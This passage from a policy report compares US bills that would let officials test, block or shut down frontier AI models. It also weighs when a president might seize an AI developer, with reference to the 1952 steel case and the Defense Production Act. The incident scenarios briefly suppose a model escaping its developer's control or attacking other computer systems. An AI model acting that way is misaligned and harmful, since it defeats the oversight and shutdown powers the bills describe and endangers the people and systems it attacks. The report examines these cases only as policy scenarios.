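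|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Place its own evaluators inside companies, set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow | Most powers would start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Independent organizations do the testing |
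| FRONTIER Act, by Representative Lori Trahan | Block dangerous models after independent assessment | No binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 | Order a company to slow or shut down a model after a serious incident | Applies only after a covered incident |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Require testing by the Energy Department and ban the deployment of models that do not comply | Asks for a plan on nationalization but grants no power to carry it out |

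The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. A Commerce Department center could require a developer to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set bounds and maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Representative Sara Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" when she announced the outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the draft, the commerce secretary would get this emergency power almost immediately.

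Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as in effect putting the administration's current practice into law, though its licensing system may make it look like the bigger change. Developers already submit models for review without a statute requiring it, so a license with written standards might give them more protection than they have now.

The original July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how an emergency order might begin. A licensed outside verifier would have continuous access to a very large developer's records. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill.

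TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The act would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A company that defied a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it could afford the fine for a long time. The government would probably also need a court order or the help of the company's cloud suppliers.

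Only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), mentions nationalization. It would set up a testing program at the Energy Department, which could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Within 360 days the program would propose a permanent system of federal oversight. PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* describes the options as running "up to nationalization" if artificial superintelligence appeared likely. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

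None of these bills would let officials take over a company and run it. Sanders's plan would come closest, through votes and board seats. The others would mostly let the government inspect a model or stop it, and those powers would not let it make a developer build something for the Army.

Passing one of them could even make a seizure harder to defend in court. Truman lost in 1952 partly because Congress had already provided other procedures for the same kind of emergency. If Congress let officials test, block and halt AI models but not take over their developers, and a president seized a developer anyway, the company's lawyers could likewise argue that Congress had considered the danger and chosen a milder remedy. That argument would be stronger if Congress had received a report on nationalization and declined to act on it.

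The SAFE AI Act is still a draft and has not been introduced. If the other four bills don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of Congress that month. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, but any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

### What would make a seizure likelier

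A declared war would have the greatest legal effect, because it would bring the Navy's 1917 requisition power into force. The Title 10 power over plants applies even if war is only imminent. War would also change how judges and the public saw a company's refusal. But the 2026 war with Iran led to no known use of these laws. War also makes owners more willing to help. In the Second World War, most seizures followed labor disputes, and relatively few followed a manufacturer's refusal to supply the armed forces.

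The effect of a severe AI incident on a president's willingness to take control of a company would depend on what went wrong. If a model escaped its developer's control, officials would want it turned off, which they could do without running the company. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, officials would have more reason to take charge of security at every developer. If a model was attacking other computer systems, officials might need its developer's best model and researchers for the defense, and would want them immediately.

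Congress can also act fast after a disaster. On September 11, 2001, private contractors screened passengers at almost all US airports. Ten weeks later, a law transferred the work to federal employees. The government took away most of the contractors' business without seizing the companies. Congress could treat AI similarly by creating a national laboratory and forbidding anyone else to train models above a certain size.

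**Refusal by a sole supplier.** Suppose only one developer had a model that could protect the country's power grid from an ongoing attack, and it refused to let the government use the model. The government could not turn to a competitor, as it did to Inland Steel in 1962 and OpenAI in 2026. The president would probably start with a compulsory order under the Defense Production Act and go to court if the company resisted. He might seize the company if he could not wait for a ruling.

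Such a refusal is unlikely, because few executives would want to defend it in public. A dispute over surveillance or autonomous weapons is more plausible, but the government could usually wait for other developers to catch up. If they were six months behind, the president would choose seizure over waiting only if the need for the capability were very urgent.

Congress could remove the main legal obstacle with a short clause in a new statute. For example, the clause could let officials take temporary possession of a developer that defied an emergency halt order, much as the Selective Service Act does when a company refuses to fill a military order. The developer could still demand compensation, but it could no longer rely on the steel ruling to get its models back.
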